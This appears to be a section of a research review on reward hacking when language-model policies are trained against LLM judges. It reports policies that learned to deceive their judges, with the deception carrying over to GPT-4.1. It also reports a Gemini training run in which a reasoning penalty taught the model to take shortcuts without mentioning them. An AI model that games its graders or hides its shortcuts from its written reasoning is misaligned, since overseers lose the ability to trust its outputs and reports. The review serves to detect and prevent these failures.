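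| Judge | Agreement with the stand-in (alpha) | Stand-in's scores for the policies, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Falling |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Falling |
| 8B, reasoning without imitating the stand-in | 0.86 | Falling |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the stand-in | 0.86 | Rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the stand-in | 0.89 | Rising |

The judge with the highest agreement also misled the policies trained with it. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the stand-in fell. With larger judges, the stand-in's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

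With the reasoning judges, the stand-in's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the policies and found that it had learned to deceive the judge into giving high scores to bad responses, using the same strategy throughout. The strategy also worked on the stand-in, even after the researchers rewrote the stand-in's instructions to warn against it.

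The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the policy on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard, by comparing its responses with another model's. The policy started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model for this benchmark, but it scored about 90% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85%. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, used a similar deception and scored 86% on those prompts, almost level with o3. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

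The reasoning judges may have copied the stand-in so closely that they shared its weaknesses, and any text that got an undeserved high score from them would also get one from the stand-in. The non-reasoning judges probably had other weaknesses, so the stand-in could detect the decline. This would also explain why the reasoning judges had to imitate the stand-in's reasoning to produce policies that it rated highly. If so, making a judge more like the model that checks it can hide reward hacking instead of preventing it.

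The policies were trained to follow general instructions, not to write rationales, and a model supplied the "truth". The experiment therefore can't show how often a policy trained on arguments would find a similar strategy. But the judge trained on LMCA, the dataset of rated philosophical critiques, scores in a single pass like the non-reasoning judges, and its low error on unseen critiques doesn't make it safe to use as a reward.

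### When a less accurate judge trains a better policy

A judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness even without deception. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had judges check responses to medical and scientific questions against a rubric. The judges gave each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models, then used the judges to train two small policies.

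With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of the four settings, but training on them produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

Ties may explain the result for the stronger judge. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Suppose six of eight responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and training can't favour either response in a tied pair. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, which gave training more differences to learn from, even though some were wrong.

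The gains were mostly small. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, one policy's score rose from 0.158 to 0.164, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.014 between runs with true-or-false verdicts. Another model graded the final policies, so any reward hacking that also raised its grades would have counted as improvement.

### Where training against a judge helped

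Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the clearest benefit of a stronger judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained with the stronger judge improved until the end of training and reached 0.316. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

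Before training, the researchers compared both judges with a panel of three leading models. On medical questions, GPT-4o mini wrongly passed 10.3% of all criteria and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed 4.8%. These false passes matter more than overall accuracy when a judge supplies the reward, because a policy can learn to write answers that get them. Wrongly failing a criterion lowers the policy's reward but gives it no error to exploit.

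Mahmoud and colleagues then tracked the criteria for which the policy newly earned credit at each checkpoint. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of the new medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o mini's false passes had therefore grown from one in ten criteria on ordinary responses to about two in three newly earned credits.

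The most common error was passing a response that met only part of a criterion, which accounted for a third of the 53,447 errors the researchers classified. For example, if a rubric requires a rationale to state and defend its key assumption, the judge might pass one that only states it. Both judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many.

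Even the successful run had a serious problem. The panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 86% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that a response met by including something, so the policy could raise its score by adding claims, whether or not they were true. The HealthBench gain may partly reflect this, because about three-quarters of that benchmark's weight is on criteria of the same kind.

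LMCA's rubric is better in this respect because errors and irrelevant material count against a critique. This protects against padding only if the judge notices the errors.

A judge can also improve responses without training the policy. Zhang and colleagues had a fixed policy write several responses to each question, and a judge picked the best using the rubric. The chosen response beat a single unselected one in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four responses and 17.2 points with forty. Because the policy doesn't change, it can't learn to exploit the judge. Generating more responses makes it more likely that one of them will exploit a weakness in the judge, but the gains kept growing up to forty responses.

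### Rewarding the written reasoning itself

Rewarding reasoning carries a further risk even if the judge is accurate. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This helps only if the model writes down what it is doing. A model that remembers that 16/64 equals 1/4 can still present a derivation. A judge of sound reasoning would probably prefer the derivation to an admission that the model remembered the answer. Training would therefore encourage the model to write a derivation however it had reached the answer, making its written reasoning sounder but less faithful to what it did.

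Google produced a similar effect by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A policy can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and this one seems to have learned to do the latter. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), says that features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If those features are a fair measure, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only mentions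 of shortcuts in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

The report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model not to mention them in the penalised run. The penalised run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

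Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who wants better rationales can instead have the judge grade only the final explanation the user reads. Training would then be less likely to produce separate reasoning that obscures how the model reached its answer.

### Held-out judges and early stopping

The training judge's scores don't reveal over-optimisation, because they keep rising. A developer can check for it by regularly grading the policy's responses with a held-out judge, one that never supplies the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this every 20 steps, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out judge. Claude cost about 20 times as much, so it was practical for occasional checks but not for grading every response.

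On scientific questions, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 67.5% around step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600. On medical questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce these opposite trends, but a bias that grew as the policy's writing changed could.

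Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. On the scientific questions, this raised the score at step 600 from about 46% to about 53% but barely changed the peak score. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better policy than training for 600 steps with criteria removed.

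Early stopping depends on a good signal of when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it gives those responses with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C)],

where x is the question, C is the rubric, o is a response and each log probability is an average per token. Δ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, including the two in which the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

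This signal can't reveal a fault in the rubric. With the stronger judge, Δ kept improving until the end of training, but when the panel judged without the rubrics, it preferred the original model.

Held-out judges can fail too. Liu and colleagues used one as the stand-in, and its rising scores gave no reason to stop training. A second held-out judge, GPT-4.1, would not have revealed the problem either. OpenAI made both judges, so one from another company might have detected the deception, but the strategy had already carried over to OpenAI's models from judges based on Alibaba's Qwen3.

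Another common precaution is to penalise the policy π for moving too far from the model it started as, π_0. For a response y to a prompt x, the penalty is a multiple of log(π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)). Liu and colleagues added this penalty to training with non-reasoning judges, but it did not prevent reward hacking.

### Retraining the judge and collecting new labels

If a policy's output no longer resembles the text the judge was trained on, a natural response is to label some of the new output and retrain the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a labeller chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

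Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Restarting each policy from the original model was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four.

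The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the labeller was a larger reward model used in place of people. Its labels were therefore correct by definition, so deceiving the labeller could not count as an error in the experiment. With a real labeller, retraining could teach the judge to reward whatever had deceived the labeller.

None of these experiments collected fresh human labels during training, so the evidence for collecting them is indirect. The best evidence is that Liu and colleagues recognised the deceptive strategy when they read the outputs, after the training judge, the stand-in and GPT-4.1 had all failed to detect it. A developer doesn't need many labels to find a trick that a policy uses often. If 3% of a policy's rationales use it, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At LMCA's pace of 5 to 15 minutes per critique, reading 100 would take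 one expert 8 to 25 hours, which is practical at a few points in training but not at every step.

The reader also has to recognise when a policy is exploiting the judge. That was easy when the outputs were plainly bad, but a policy rewarded for its arguments might learn to make weak arguments more convincing. Expert readers could miss this too, and the next judge, trained on their labels, would then learn to reward it.
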